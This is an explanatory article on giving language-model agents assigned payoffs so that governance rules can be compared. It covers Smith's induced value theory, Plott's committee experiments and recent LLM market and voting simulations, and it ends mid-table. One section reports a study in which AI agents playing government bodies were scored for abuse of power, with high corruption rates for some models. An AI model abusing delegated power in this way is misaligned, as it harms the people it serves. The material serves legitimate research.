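# Giving simulated agents controlled preferences so that governance outcomes can be compared

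## How experimental economists give subjects known preferences

In economics, an institution is a set of rules that determine who may act, what each participant sees, and how individual actions produce a collective outcome. Examples include majority voting, sealed-bid auctions, and procedures for assigning pupils to schools. Researchers have begun to test such rules on stand-in populations, which are groups of language-model agents that take the place of people or deployed AI systems in an evaluation. They compare governance outcomes, such as the policy a group chooses, the total payoff, or how the payoff is distributed.

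Suppose one committee votes by simple majority among a road, a park and a clinic, and picks the road. Another committee scores the same options by points and picks the clinic. The voting rule may have made the difference, or the second committee may have had more members who cared about health care. A researcher working with people can assign members to committees at random and repeat the exercise until differences in taste average out. This may fail with language-model agents, because the same model may act on different preferences under different rules. For example, instructions that describe an auction could make every copy of the model bargain harder than instructions that describe a committee, and assigning copies at random would not remove that effect.

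Experimental economists give human subjects known preferences by paying them according to a schedule that the experimenter writes. A subject who earns $10 if the road wins and $2 if the clinic wins has a reason to want the road, and the experimenter knows exactly how large that reason is. A preference that a subject acts on because of such a schedule is called an induced preference. Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for establishing laboratory experiments as a tool of economics, developed induced value theory to explain when the method succeeds and when it fails.

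Researchers have already applied this idea to language models. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) built small markets in which five agents seek partners among five others, as job seekers do among companies. They assigned each agent a preference ranking and ran the same sets of rankings through two forms of free negotiation and five centralized matching procedures, 100 times for each combination. The centralized procedures generally gave more stable matches, meaning that fewer pairs of agents would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. But the researchers computed stability from the assigned rankings, so the measure does not describe the actual market if an agent acted on something else. Results from deferred acceptance, a standard matching procedure, are somewhat reassuring, because agents reported their assigned rankings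 truthfully much more often than human subjects, who did so 45 to 55 percent of the time in a comparable experiment. In free negotiation, however, agents submit no ranking, so the same check is not possible.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how this becomes conversation. Software samples a word or piece of a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far is the context, and the part a researcher writes beforehand is the prompt. To make an agent, a programmer adds a loop that inserts messages from other participants and treats some of the model's text as actions, such as a bid or a vote.

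After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model first learns to simulate many characters, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. An agent therefore enters an experiment with default leanings, which it shows when nobody has assigned it a preference. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had several models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, consistently gave away half, more than human subjects give on average. In the related ultimatum game, the responder can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. As the responder,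 GPT-4o was willing to accept a single dollar in all 100 runs. A researcher who wants such an agent to pursue its own earnings has to overcome its tendencies to give generously and accept low offers.

An assigned preference, by contrast, usually exists only as text in the context. Shanahan and colleagues compare an agent to an improvising actor, because the prompt describes a character briefly and the later conversation can add to that description or override it. In their example, a model asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Having the agent write the object down in the context fixes this. By the same reasoning, an agent told only to "have a strong preference" among three policies may have no particular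 preference until it has to answer.

### Paying by schedule

*Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) traces the economists' method to Edward Chamberlin, who ran trading games in his Harvard classroom and published the results in 1948. Chamberlin gave each student a card. A buyer's card stated the value of one unit of an imaginary good and a seller's card stated its cost, so a buyer's profit was value minus price and a seller's profit was price minus cost. The cards together determined the supply and demand curves, so Chamberlin could calculate the outcome predicted by competitive theory before anyone traded. In 39 of 46 sessions the students traded more units than predicted, usually at a lower average price. He concluded that the theory could not account for markets where traders do not know the equilibrium in advance.

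Smith had taken part in the exercise as a graduate student. In 1955, awake at three in the morning, he thought of keeping the cards and changing the trading rules. Chamberlin's students had wandered around the room bargaining in pairs. Smith's subjects called out bids and offers to the whole room, an arrangement known as a double auction, and they traded over several "days" with the same values each day. Prices and quantities now came close to the competitive prediction, over and over, with different supply and demand curves. Because the cards fixed what a unit was worth to each trader, nobody could put the contrast with Chamberlin down to a peculiar taste for the good, and the trading arrangements became the obvious suspect. (Smith had changed two of them at once, public bidding and repetition, so the contrast alone could not show which one mattered.)

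Subjects earned only hypothetical profits in Chamberlin's games and in the experiments Smith published in 1962. In his next published experiment, in 1964, Smith visited a colleague's class at Purdue unannounced and paid subjects real money. Successful subjects left with the equivalent of about $35 in 2002 prices.

Experimenters can use cash to give a subject a known preference even though they don't know what cash is worth to that subject. Smith's explanation starts from an assumption he called nonsatiation. Under this assumption, an autonomous person given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they bring will always take the one that brings more. Smith introduced it in *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (*American Economic Review*, 1976) and restated it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980).

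Suppose the experimenter promises to pay a buyer a total of $R(q)$ for acquiring $q$ units, with each further unit adding less than the one before. The buyer pays sellers a price $p$ per unit and keeps $R(q) - pq$. Let $U$ stand for the buyer's utility for money, which nobody can observe. The buyer chooses $q$ to make $U(R(q) - pq)$ as large as possible, and at the best quantity the derivative is zero:

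$$[R'(q) - p] \cdot U'(R(q) - pq) = 0$$

Nonsatiation means that $U'$ is greater than zero, so both sides can be divided by it. What remains is

$$R'(q) = p$$

The buyer goes on buying until the payment for one more unit has fallen to the price. The unknown utility has dropped out, and the experimenter wrote everything that is left. A redemption table of the kind subjects receive makes this concrete:

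| Units bought | Total paid by the experimenter | Added by the last unit | Buyer's profit at a price of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| 2 | $18 | $8 | $8 |
| 3 | $24 | $6 | $9 |
| 4 | $28 | $4 | $8 |
| 5 | $30 | $2 | $5 |

At a price of $5 the buyer takes three units, since a fourth would cost $5 and bring in only $4. At $7 the buyer takes two. A rich subject and a poor one should make the same choices, even if a dollar matters less to the rich one, because both prefer more money to less. Market demand is the sum of what all buyers take at each price. If a second buyer's units bring in $9, $7, $4 and $1, that buyer takes two at $5, so total demand at that price is five.

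The derivation covers amounts the subject is sure to receive. When a payoff depends on chance, as when a bid may or may not win, the shape of $U$ matters again, because a cautious bidder and a bold one may rank gambles differently even though both like money. Bergstrom's list of regularities in Smith's auction experiments includes the failure of equilibrium models that assume every bidder has the same attitude to risk.

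Smith gives a second version that bears more directly on governance. Each member of a group receives a payment $V(y, X)$, where $y$ is the amount of a private good the member keeps and $X$ is the amount of a public good on which the whole group must agree. The rate at which a member would give up $y$ for more $X$ is the ratio of the two marginal utilities:

$$\frac{U' \cdot V_X}{U' \cdot V_y} = \frac{V_X}{V_y}$$

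Here $V_X$ and $V_y$ are the changes in the payment from a little more of each good. The utility for money cancels again. The experimenter can also make the payment fall as $X$ rises for some members and rise for others, so that the project harms some and benefits others. This creates a group with a known conflict of interest, and committee experiments use the same method.

Smith argued that value of this kind is common in real economies, in reply to the complaint that it is artificial. An investor would have no reason to buy a share in Chrysler if it carried no claim on the company's earnings and assets. Bonds, options and paper money also get their value from the rights that come with them, and a redemption table gives a subject a similar claim on the experimenter.

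Known preferences also give experimenters a benchmark for judging results, which field data rarely provide. The 1980 chapter reports two experiments in which Smith tested the economist Kenneth Arrow's theory that the price in a market with steadily rising demand always stays below the market-clearing level. Smith could test this because he had assigned the traders' preferences and so knew the market-clearing price, which nobody could have known in an ordinary market. He raised demand between trading periods by collecting the buyers' cards and handing out new ones with higher values. The subjects knew only that they had new cards. By the fifth period of the first experiment, which had 27 traders, all contracts but one were at or above the market-clearing price of $3.00, contrary to the theory.

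### Where payment can fail

In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*, a 1991 reprint of his 1982 *American Economic Review* article, Smith credits Louis Wilde with integrating and extending his earlier remarks, and aims to give a more complete account of the method. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides updated in 2026, summarizes the article's conditions as nonsatiation, salience, dominance, privacy and parallelism. Nonsatiation is defined for a *costless* choice by an *autonomous* individual, and Smith treated both adjectives as warnings. People value the process of deciding, the end result and what others receive, and any of these can compete with the payment.

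Salience requires that a subject's reward depend on the subject's decisions, in a way the subject understands. Healy's example of a payment that fails this test is the fee people get for showing up. However large the fee is, it stays the same whatever they do, so it gives them no reason to prefer one choice to another. A payment rule that subjects misread also fails, because it induces a different preference from the one the experimenter specified. Bergstrom uses the term more broadly, to also require payments large enough to make subjects try, but that requirement is better kept separate and called dominance.

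Dominance means that the assigned payoffs outweigh everything else the subject cares about in the task. The most obvious competing concern is effort. In the table above, the third unit adds only $1 of profit at a price of $5. If the buyer would pay $1.50 to avoid following the bids and making an offer, the buyer stops at two units, and the demand the experimenter calculated is wrong. Smith conceded that this creates a "principle of indeterminacy", because the experimenter sets the gross value of a choice but never observes how much the subject minds the effort, and so never knows the net value exactly. He therefore kept tasks simple relative to the rewards and paid a small commission, 5 cents per trade in the 1980 experiments, so that a trade with almost no profit was still worth making.

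Subjects may also enjoy a game for its own sake. Smith did not generally see this as a problem. If subjects enjoy make-believe profit, and enjoy larger profits more, that enjoyment reinforces the cash incentive. But if they enjoy something the payoff schedule does not reward, such as closing many deals, the payoffs must be large enough to outweigh that enjoyment. Subjects may also care about the good being traded, which is one reason to use an abstract commodity instead of, say, medicine. Wang and colleagues list context-neutral instructions among the established principles of human experiments. Hoshino and colleagues deliberately did the opposite, presenting their agents as job seekers, high school applicants or parents looking for nursery places in different versions, to see whether formally identical markets behave differently under different stories.

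No feasible payment reliably outweighs a sense of fairness or envy, so experimenters address concern for other people's payoffs through privacy instead. Each subject knows only their own payoffs. A buyer who cannot see what the seller earns has no basis for acting on fairness or resentment, and Healy adds that privacy removes the wish to finish ahead of everyone else. Smith thought privacy was realistic as well as convenient, since people in actual markets cannot see how much others value things either.

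In slides for students, Healy asks whether an experimenter should want to remove concern for others at all. The answer depends on what the experiment is for. A researcher who wants to know what a voting rule does with a given set of interests needs those interests fixed, and concern for others that varies between sessions makes that harder. But if the aim is to predict how neighbors would use the rule, removing this concern leaves out something that neighbors have. The experimenter could also write concern for others into the schedule, by paying one subject partly according to another's earnings, and would then at least know how much of it there was.

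Parallelism is the proposition that laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory where similar conditions prevail. Violating it, unlike violating the other precepts, would leave the experiment's internal logic intact. Smith argued that a critic who calls an experiment unrealistic should be able to point to field data that differ from the laboratory results, and is otherwise speculating. He also argued that an experiment need not look like the world, since physicists learned that gravity bends light by observing stars near the edge of the sun during an eclipse, and nobody objected that eclipses are uncommon. Healy, following the economist Alvin Roth, more modestly treats experiments as provocative examples that field researchers ought to consider, with no guarantee that the results will hold in the field. For language models, whether the findings carry over is a further question.

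### When rewards are weak or payoffs are public

An experimenter can test the effect of a reward by changing its size. Bergstrom reports that in Smith's later work, inexperienced subjects approached theoretically rational behavior faster when the rewards were larger. A difference in rewards alone can therefore distort a comparison of two institutions. If subjects earn less under one rule, they may take longer to settle into stable behavior, and the delay will look like a defect of the rule.

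In the 1980 chapter, Smith applied the same caution to Hess's earlier study of double auctions. Hess had led subjects to expect prices to rise by 10 cents each period, and actual prices then strayed from their theoretical values. But the subjects received no cash profits, which Smith noted may affect the outcome. In his own two experiments with rising demand, Smith paid traders their profits plus the commission. There too, the experience of rising prices eventually pushed contract prices above the clearing price.

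A lapse of privacy would be harder to interpret, because prices could change for at least two reasons if every trader could see every payoff. Traders might begin to care about how the gains were divided, or sellers who could see how much a buyer stood to gain might hold out for more. In the second case, the induced preferences would be intact and the subjects would only be using new information. Either way, an experimenter who compares two institutions but lets traders see each other's payoffs under only one of them may find a difference in prices that the trading rule didn't cause.

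A simple market has a clear prediction to compare results with, so the same failures would be harder to notice in a more complicated setting. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, observes that every test of a theory also tests auxiliary assumptions, including that the payoffs are adequate and the instructions are clear. When subjects behave unexpectedly, the theory may be wrong, or the subjects may never have had the preferences the experimenter meant to give them.

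### Instructions in place of payment

Nobody can pay a language model the way Smith paid his subjects. Starting from induced value theory, Wang and colleagues conclude that the feasible alternative is to tell the model to maximize a hypothetical payoff. Of the twelve published studies they reviewed, four put a hypothetical incentive in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. In their own tests, removing the incentive made no substantial difference to how rational the models' choices were. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the incentive is unnecessary, because their measure of rationality only tests whether choices are consistent with maximizing *some* goal. An agent that always splits the money evenly can score perfectly while ignoring the payoffs in its prompt.

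*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also provides direct evidence that offering a model something it appears to value does not work like a wage. In its experiments, explicit exhortation and an instruction to play a relevant role both changed the quality of the models' writing, but offering outcomes that the same models had rated highly did not. The models had room to improve, since a plain request for effort easily beat the baseline.

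Experimental economists have generally distinguished their method from role-playing. Coursey writes in the encyclopedia entry *Experimental Economics* that economic experiments "are not simulations or role-playing exercises." Smith was less strict. In his 1980 chapter, he allowed that instructing subjects to act as if profits were real can also induce value, and can be "useful and informative." His own 1962 markets supported this, since they converged without any money changing hands. But he wrote that results from role-playing are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task.

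A prompt that states an agent's payoffs is much closer to those instructions than to a cash payment, and it seems to share their weakness. When Wang and colleagues changed only the answer format, from an open reply to a list of options, choices shifted significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and game they tested.

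## Designing a comparison that changes only the rules

The economist Charles Plott, who helped carry Smith's method from markets to committees, put the logic of these experiments into what he called the "fundamental equation." Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, give it as

$$\text{preferences} \circ \text{institutions} \circ \text{physical possibilities} = \text{outcomes}$$

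If outcomes differ while preferences and physical possibilities stay the same, the institution caused the difference. Plott needed two axioms to study this in a laboratory. The first is that an institution works the same way wherever people's preferences come from, as long as the preferences stay the same. The second is that it works the same way whatever the alternatives are, so a point on a blackboard can stand in for a tax rate. Preferences are hard to hold fixed in language-model agents, because changing the rules also changes the text that the preferences come from.

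### Payoffs and benchmarks

The researcher starts with numbers, one for every agent and every possible outcome, and leaves the wording of the prompts for later. Suppose seven voters must choose among policies A, B and C, with these assigned payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Each of two voters | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Each of two voters | 0 | 100 | 40 |
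| Total for all seven | 300 | 530 | 280 |

The next step, before running any agent, is to work out what each institution would produce if all seven acted on these payoffs. Under plurality rule, each voter names one policy and the policy with the most votes wins. If everyone votes sincerely, meaning for the policy that gives them the highest payoff, A gets three votes and B and C get two each, so A wins. Under pairwise majority rule, voters compare the policies two at a time, and a policy that beats each of the others wins. B beats A four to three and C five to two, so B wins. A would also lose to C four to three, so plurality picks the only policy that a majority would reject in favor of either alternative.

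Efficiency is the total assigned payoff realized, as a share of the largest total possible. If $v_i(x)$ is the payoff to voter $i$ from policy $x$, then

$$E(x) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(x)}{\max_y \sum_i v_i(y)}$$

This gives 530/530, or 100 percent, for B and 300/530, or 57 percent, for A. Drawing a policy from a hat would give an average total of 370, or 70 percent, so sincere plurality voting does worse than chance here. Without that comparison, 57 percent might pass for a partial success. The table also shows who gains: A pays three voters 100 and the other four nothing, while B pays nobody less than 60. (Adding payoffs across voters makes sense only because the researcher wrote them all in the same unit.)

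The plurality benchmark depends on sincere voting. If the two voters who like C best switch to B, B wins four to three and they get 60 each instead of nothing. They can plan this only if they know or can guess what the others want, so the researcher has to decide in advance what agents will know about each other. Predictions for both sincere and strategic voting are worth writing down, because the gap between the two institutions is 43 percentage points with sincere voters and disappears if those two voters are strategic.

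### What to hold fixed

Both groups need the same model version, sampling settings, payoffs, number of agents and background story, and the same opportunities to talk and to reason before acting. Some text has to change, because agents must learn how their votes will count. The researcher can write the prompt once, leave one slot for the rules, and fill it with descriptions that are similar in length and tone and give no voting advice. A neutral name such as "procedure 1" is safer than "plurality rule," since a model's training text contains many opinions about the latter.

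The ballot is harder to keep constant. Plurality needs one name from each voter and pairwise majority needs a comparison of every pair, and Wang and colleagues found that the answer format alone can change a model's choices. One solution is to ask every agent for a full ranking under both rules and count the votes in code. The researcher can then count a single set of rankings both ways, which isolates the effect of the counting method, and separately collect new rankings from agents who have read each rule. With sincere voters, both comparisons give the 43-point gap. If the new rankings give a smaller gap, the agents voted differently after reading the rules. They may have voted strategically, or the description may have changed what they were trying to get, and the researcher can't tell which from the rankings alone.

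Luck can also differ between the groups. Suppose the researcher adds a third institution, a runoff between the two policies with the most first-choice votes. B and C tie for second place, so a random draw decides which of them faces A. Either one then beats A, but efficiency is 100 percent if B wins the draw and 53 percent if C does. To test whether discussion before the runoff helps, the researcher does ten runs with discussion and ten without. B could easily win the draw seven times in one group and four times in the other, which would look like an effect of 14 percentage points. Programs make random choices with a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If each run with discussion shares a seed with a run without it, the draw comes out the same way in both and cancels out of the comparison.

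The general reason is a standard formula for the variance of a difference. For efficiencies $E_1$ and $E_2$ under two institutions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(E_1 - E_2) = \mathrm{Var}(E_1) + \mathrm{Var}(E_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(E_1, E_2)$$

When two institutions are run with the same seeds, a run that goes well under one tends to go well under the other. This raises the covariance between their outcomes, so the same number of runs gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. The seed should also determine which agent gets which payoffs, the order in which options appear and agents speak, and the timing of any outside event. It usually does not control how the model samples words, so two runs with the same seed and rules can still end differently. Repeating runs with the same seed and rules shows how large that variation is, and a gap between two institutions is weak evidence that the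 rules matter unless it is clearly larger.

The score should come from the payoff schedule and the outcome the code recorded. If the schedule gives an agent 0 for policy A and A is chosen, the agent's score is 0, even if it writes that A is a fair compromise and that it is satisfied. Such statements can help a researcher find out what went wrong in a run, but they would be a biased measure of success because some institutions give agents more chances to express agreement than others. A committee that deliberates for ten rounds could sound more satisfied than one that votes in silence, regardless of what either chose.

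### Committees paid by the outcome

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, used assigned payoffs to study politics. Each of their 65 five-person committees had to choose one point on a blackboard. Palfrey (2005), in *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*, explains that the blackboard's two dimensions could represent issues such as defense spending and tax rates, but that the experimenters left them unlabeled to keep the context neutral. Each member received cash that depended on the committee's final point. Points of equal payment formed circles or ellipses around the member's best point, which differed from member to member. A committee began at a point that paid everyone badly. Members raised their hands to propose other points, and a proposed point replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn.

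The main prediction to test was the core, which under majority rule is the set of points that no majority would vote to leave. In one configuration, the five members' best points were (30, 52), (39, 68), (62, 109), (165, 32) and (25, 72). The core is the single point (39, 68), which is one member's best point, because the other four members' best points form two pairs on opposite sides of it. Any move away from (39, 68) takes that member and at least one member of each pair further from their best points, so at least three of the five vote against it.

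When a core existed, outcomes clustered near it, though few landed exactly on it. The core predicted outcomes better than any of the 15 competing hypotheses. In another configuration, the experimenters moved one member's best point a short distance so that no core existed. Outcomes still clustered in much the same way, although many theorists at the time thought that anything could happen without a core.

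*Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) reports that outcomes ended an average of 4.8 units from the core when payments were high and more than 20 units when they were low. Both conditions used majority rule, so the rules cannot explain the difference. Fiorina and Plott thought the difference large enough to call into question the political relevance of many psychology experiments with unmotivated subjects. Palfrey describes it more mildly, as greater variance when payments were low.

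Small procedural choices also mattered. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a session ended once a proposal had defeated five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott found that this stopping rule would have changed 17 of 40 outcomes in their first series, assuming that members would have made the same proposals and cast the same votes. This is like counting one set of ballots two ways.

Fiorina and Plott varied preferences and stakes but kept majority rule. Kormendi and Plott took the configuration with its core at (39, 68) and changed the rule in some committees so that only one member, the convener, could put a proposal to a vote. Theory predicts that this change expands the core into a line from (39, 68) to the convener's best point. Committees without a convener ended an average of 2.2 units from (39, 68). When the convener was the member whose best point was (165, 32), outcomes averaged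 nearly 50 units from (39, 68) but stayed within about 5 units of the predicted line. The members' payoffs were identical under both rules, so the convener's power is the natural explanation for the difference.

One committee adopted a point without its convener's vote. Nobody had supervised the meetings, and Kormendi and Plott suspected that the members had misunderstood the convener's powers or that the convener had given up those powers. In a simulation, code can enforce the rule that the convener's vote is required, although an agent can still misunderstand it.

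These subjects were business students who earned points toward a course grade instead of cash. Each student's points depended on how well they did compared with students who had the same payoffs in other committees, so members of the same committee did not compete with each other for grades. To test whether this reward worked, the researchers included majority-rule committees and compared their results with those of earlier experiments that paid cash. A researcher who replaces payment with instructions can make the same check by starting with an institution whose outcome under given payoffs is well established.

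Even cash payoffs do not always determine the result. In the three-person committee experiments that first tested the core under a convener, the core was also the fair outcome, in that it gave something to everyone. Palfrey reports that when Eavey and Miller made the fair outcome different from the core, committees chose the fair outcome eight times out of ten. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of the 1978 configurations but had each committee make several decisions, and outcomes moved away from the core over time. A benchmark for a single decision may therefore be wrong for a long run of decisions.

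### One market under five trading rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to this design with language models. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per period. The buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades produce gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in total, and a fourth would reduce the total. Competitive theory predicts a price between 65 and 70. The agents never saw these benchmarks, which Chupilkin used only for scoring. Each agent knew its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods in its market.

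The five institutions differed in how a trade came about:

- In the call market, everyone submitted a sealed offer, and code matched the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In the posted-offer market, sellers named prices and each buyer accepted one or passed.
- In the posted-bid market, buyers named prices and each seller accepted one or passed.
- In the continuous double auction, agents arrived one at a time in random order, and could accept a standing offer or post their own.
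- In bilateral bargaining, code paired buyers and sellers at random, and a pair traded if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask.

Fixed seeds determined the arrival order, the pairing and how ties were broken. Chupilkin ran ten five-period markets for each combination of institution and model, which gave 200 independent markets and 1,000 market periods. The periods within a market are not independent, because agents in later periods had seen the earlier ones, so the error bars correctly treat the market as the unit.

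| Institution | Trades per period | Efficiency, all models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 2.55 | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 2.42 | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted-offer market | 1.52 | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted-bid market | 1.41 | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
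| Bilateral bargaining | 1.91 | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The same agents with the same payoffs realized between 56.4 and 88.6 percent of the possible gains, depending on the rules. Assigned payoffs also help to show where gains were lost. The two posted-price markets lost gains mostly because some trades never happened. The double auction had nearly as many trades as the call market, but some of them must have matched the wrong buyers and sellers. Three well-matched trades are worth 40 each on average, and fewer would average more, so the double auction's 2.42 trades per period would have realized at least 81 percent of the possible gains if they had been well matched. They realized 71.5 percent. This kind of loss occurs when, for instance, a buyer with a value of 50 arrives early and takes the cheapest seller's unit. Bilateral bargaining had the lowest efficiency even though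 its prices were closest to the competitive range, so a researcher who looked only at prices would have ranked it first.

The ranking of the models also changed with the institution. Gemini was the best model in the call market and in bargaining, but by far the worst in the double auction. Claude Sonnet was the worst in the call market and second best in the double auction. For governance research, the more serious problem is that the ranking of institutions changed with the model. The call market produced the best results for three models, and the double auction did for Claude Sonnet. Bargaining ranked second for Gemini and last for the other three. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. A comparison of rules that uses only one model may not hold for another.

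Chupilkin describes the agents as facing fixed payoffs while only the rules vary, but the system instruction also told buyers not to bid above their value and sellers not to ask below their cost. The code enforced these limits by lowering any bid that was too high and raising any ask that was too low. The limits applied under all five institutions, so they cannot by themselves explain the differences between them, but they do make it harder to know whether the agents were pursuing profit. An agent that did not try to make a profit, and always offered its exact value or cost, would still obey the instruction. A call market full of such agents would be 100 percent efficient, which is what Gemini achieved.

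The limits may also have hidden evidence about the preferences. If a seller had tried to give its unit away out of generosity, the code would have recorded an offer at cost. This possibility seems worth checking because the side that named the prices gave most of the gains away. Buyers got 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers named them. Chupilkin suggests that the side naming the prices made its offers attractive enough to be accepted. That would fit a cautious trader who wants profit, but it would also fit one that is generous by default. A further condition could help separate these explanations by stating the payoffs, dropping the prohibition and the caps, and counting how often agents make offers at a loss.

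Two other details limit what can be concluded from the experiment about particular institutions. The prompt named each institution, so a model could draw on anything in its training text about double auctions. Each agent also arrived only once per period in the double auction, whereas Smith's subjects could keep calling out bids and offers, so the 71.5 percent figure applies to this one-visit version.

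### When the population changes with the regime

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) asked whether corruption among AI agents depends on the form of government. Each agent played an official body, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own objectives and powers. The researchers used three government templates, which they called communist, socialist and federal and did not intend as models of real countries. A separate language model read the transcripts in segments and scored each segment for abuse of power. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment's score passed the threshold.

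GPT-5 mini failed in 87.5 percent of runs under the communist template, 75 percent under the federal one and 30 percent under the socialist one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rates were 40, 80 and 10 percent, so the worst template differed between the two models. Four smaller Qwen models failed in at least 70 percent of runs under every template, and two of them failed every time. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that among models that do not fail almost everywhere, governance structure matters more than the choice of model. Each combination of model and template had only 8 to 12 runs, so these rates are imprecise. For GPT-5 mini, the 95 percent confidence interval is 47 to 99.7 percent under the communist template and 7 to 65 percent under the socialist one.

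The main problem is that the templates differed in much more than their rules, which a larger sample would not fix. The federal template had 28 agents, the communist one 21 and the socialist one 23. The federal roster included a Federal Reserve and a Supreme Court, and the communist roster a Politburo and a central planning authority, each with objectives suited to its role. The economic background also changed, from a market economy to central planning. According to the paper's notes on reproducibility, the program computed its seeds from the experiment's name and the type of government. Those seeds controlled the agents' alignment and the schedule of economic shocks, so both may also have differed between regimes.

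The scoring adds a further complication. If each segment has a probability $p$ of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a run with $n$ segments counts as a failure with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at half a percent, a run of 100 segments has a 39 percent chance of failing and a run of 200 has a 63 percent chance, though the agents behave no worse in the longer run. S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that differences in run length can affect their rates. Their study also had no payoff schedule, so all the evidence comes from what the agents wrote. The scoring model was reasonably accurate. On a random sample of 200 segments, human raters confirmed 82 percent of the segments the model had flagged, and the model had caught 74 percent of those the raters considered corrupt.

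The researchers tested whether the models were reacting to politically charged words. They reran GPT-5 mini without the labels "communist," "socialist" and "us_federal," and reported the same broad pattern, without giving rates. This is some evidence that the labels alone did not produce the result, at least for that model. But an agent that plays the Politburo can infer the regime without the label, and the rosters, objectives and economies still differed. The researchers can therefore attribute the differences in outcomes only to the templates as whole packages, because they cannot tell whether an elected parliament, a different set of ministries or the description of the economy reduced corruption. To isolate oversight, a researcher would keep one roster with one set of objectives and change only who may audit or veto whom.

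*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi et al., 2026) held the population constant. It first simulated an economy, which gave each of 100 voters a set of opinions and a history of income, taxes and benefits. The same voters then chose among seven hypothetical parties under five electoral systems: plurality in a single-member district, three systems in which each voter has one vote and the top two, three or four candidates win, and proportional representation. They voted once without information about the other voters and again after seeing the first-round totals. Differences between the systems' results therefore cannot be due to differences in the voters' economic circumstances.

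But the advice to voters did change. Under plurality and the related systems, the prompt discussed wasted votes, permitted strategic voting and named the likely winners. Under proportional representation, it allowed voters to consider the poll but named no likely winners. Onami and colleagues note that their comparison therefore captures responses to this guidance as well as to the poll. They measured how concentrated the votes were with the effective number of candidates, $1/\sum_j f_j^2$, where $f_j$ is candidate $j$'s share of the vote. Two candidates with half the votes each give a value of 2. For the model Qwen3-14B, the effective number fell after the poll from 4.22 to 2.27 under plurality and from 4.40 to 2.20 under proportional representation. Voters had much less reason to abandon hopeless candidates under proportional representation, so even under plurality the agents may simply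 have followed the poll rather than voted strategically.

The voters had personas and opinions but no assigned payoffs, so the experiment cannot show which electoral system served them best. The legislators in a later stage of the same simulation had a payoff formula, with one term for their district's interests and one for their party's position. Onami and colleagues removed one element of the legislative process at a time and counted how many bills switched between passing and failing. Removing party discipline reversed 29 percent of the outcomes, removing district interests 20 percent, and removing the committee stage 18 percent. Only removing the committee stage changes an institution in the sense of Plott's equation, because party and district are part of the legislators' preferences. Since the models sample their words at random, some outcomes would presumably also change if the researchers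 reran the simulation with nothing removed, and the 18 percent should be compared with that rate.

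## Choosing how to give an agent its preferences

To make the agents act on a payoff schedule like the one for the seven voters, a researcher can put the schedule in the prompt (as a table, a formula or a description of a person), train the model further, or alter the model's internal state while it runs. These methods differ in how precisely they set a preference, what else they change and how much access to the model they need.

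### The same voters written three ways

A table of preferences can fit in one line of the prompt. One of the three voters who like policy A best could be told, "You receive 100 points if the group chooses A, 70 if it chooses B and 0 if it chooses C." This is exact for the three listed policies, but if the institution allows amendments, the agent has to guess what an unlisted policy would be worth. The table also doesn't specify the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose this voter can secure B by compromising now, or can hold out for a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. Both are worth 70 points on average. An instruction to maximize expected points would at least specify that the voter should be indifferent between them.

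A formula covers policies that nobody has listed. Suppose A spends $10 million on roads, C spends $10 million on clinics, and B spends $6 million on each. With $r$ for millions spent on roads and $h$ for millions spent on clinics, these formulas reproduce the original payoffs:

| | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | $15r + 5h - 50$ | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Each of two voters | $10h$ | 0 | 60 | 100 |
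| Each of two voters | $38r + 42h - 380$ | 0 | 100 | 40 |

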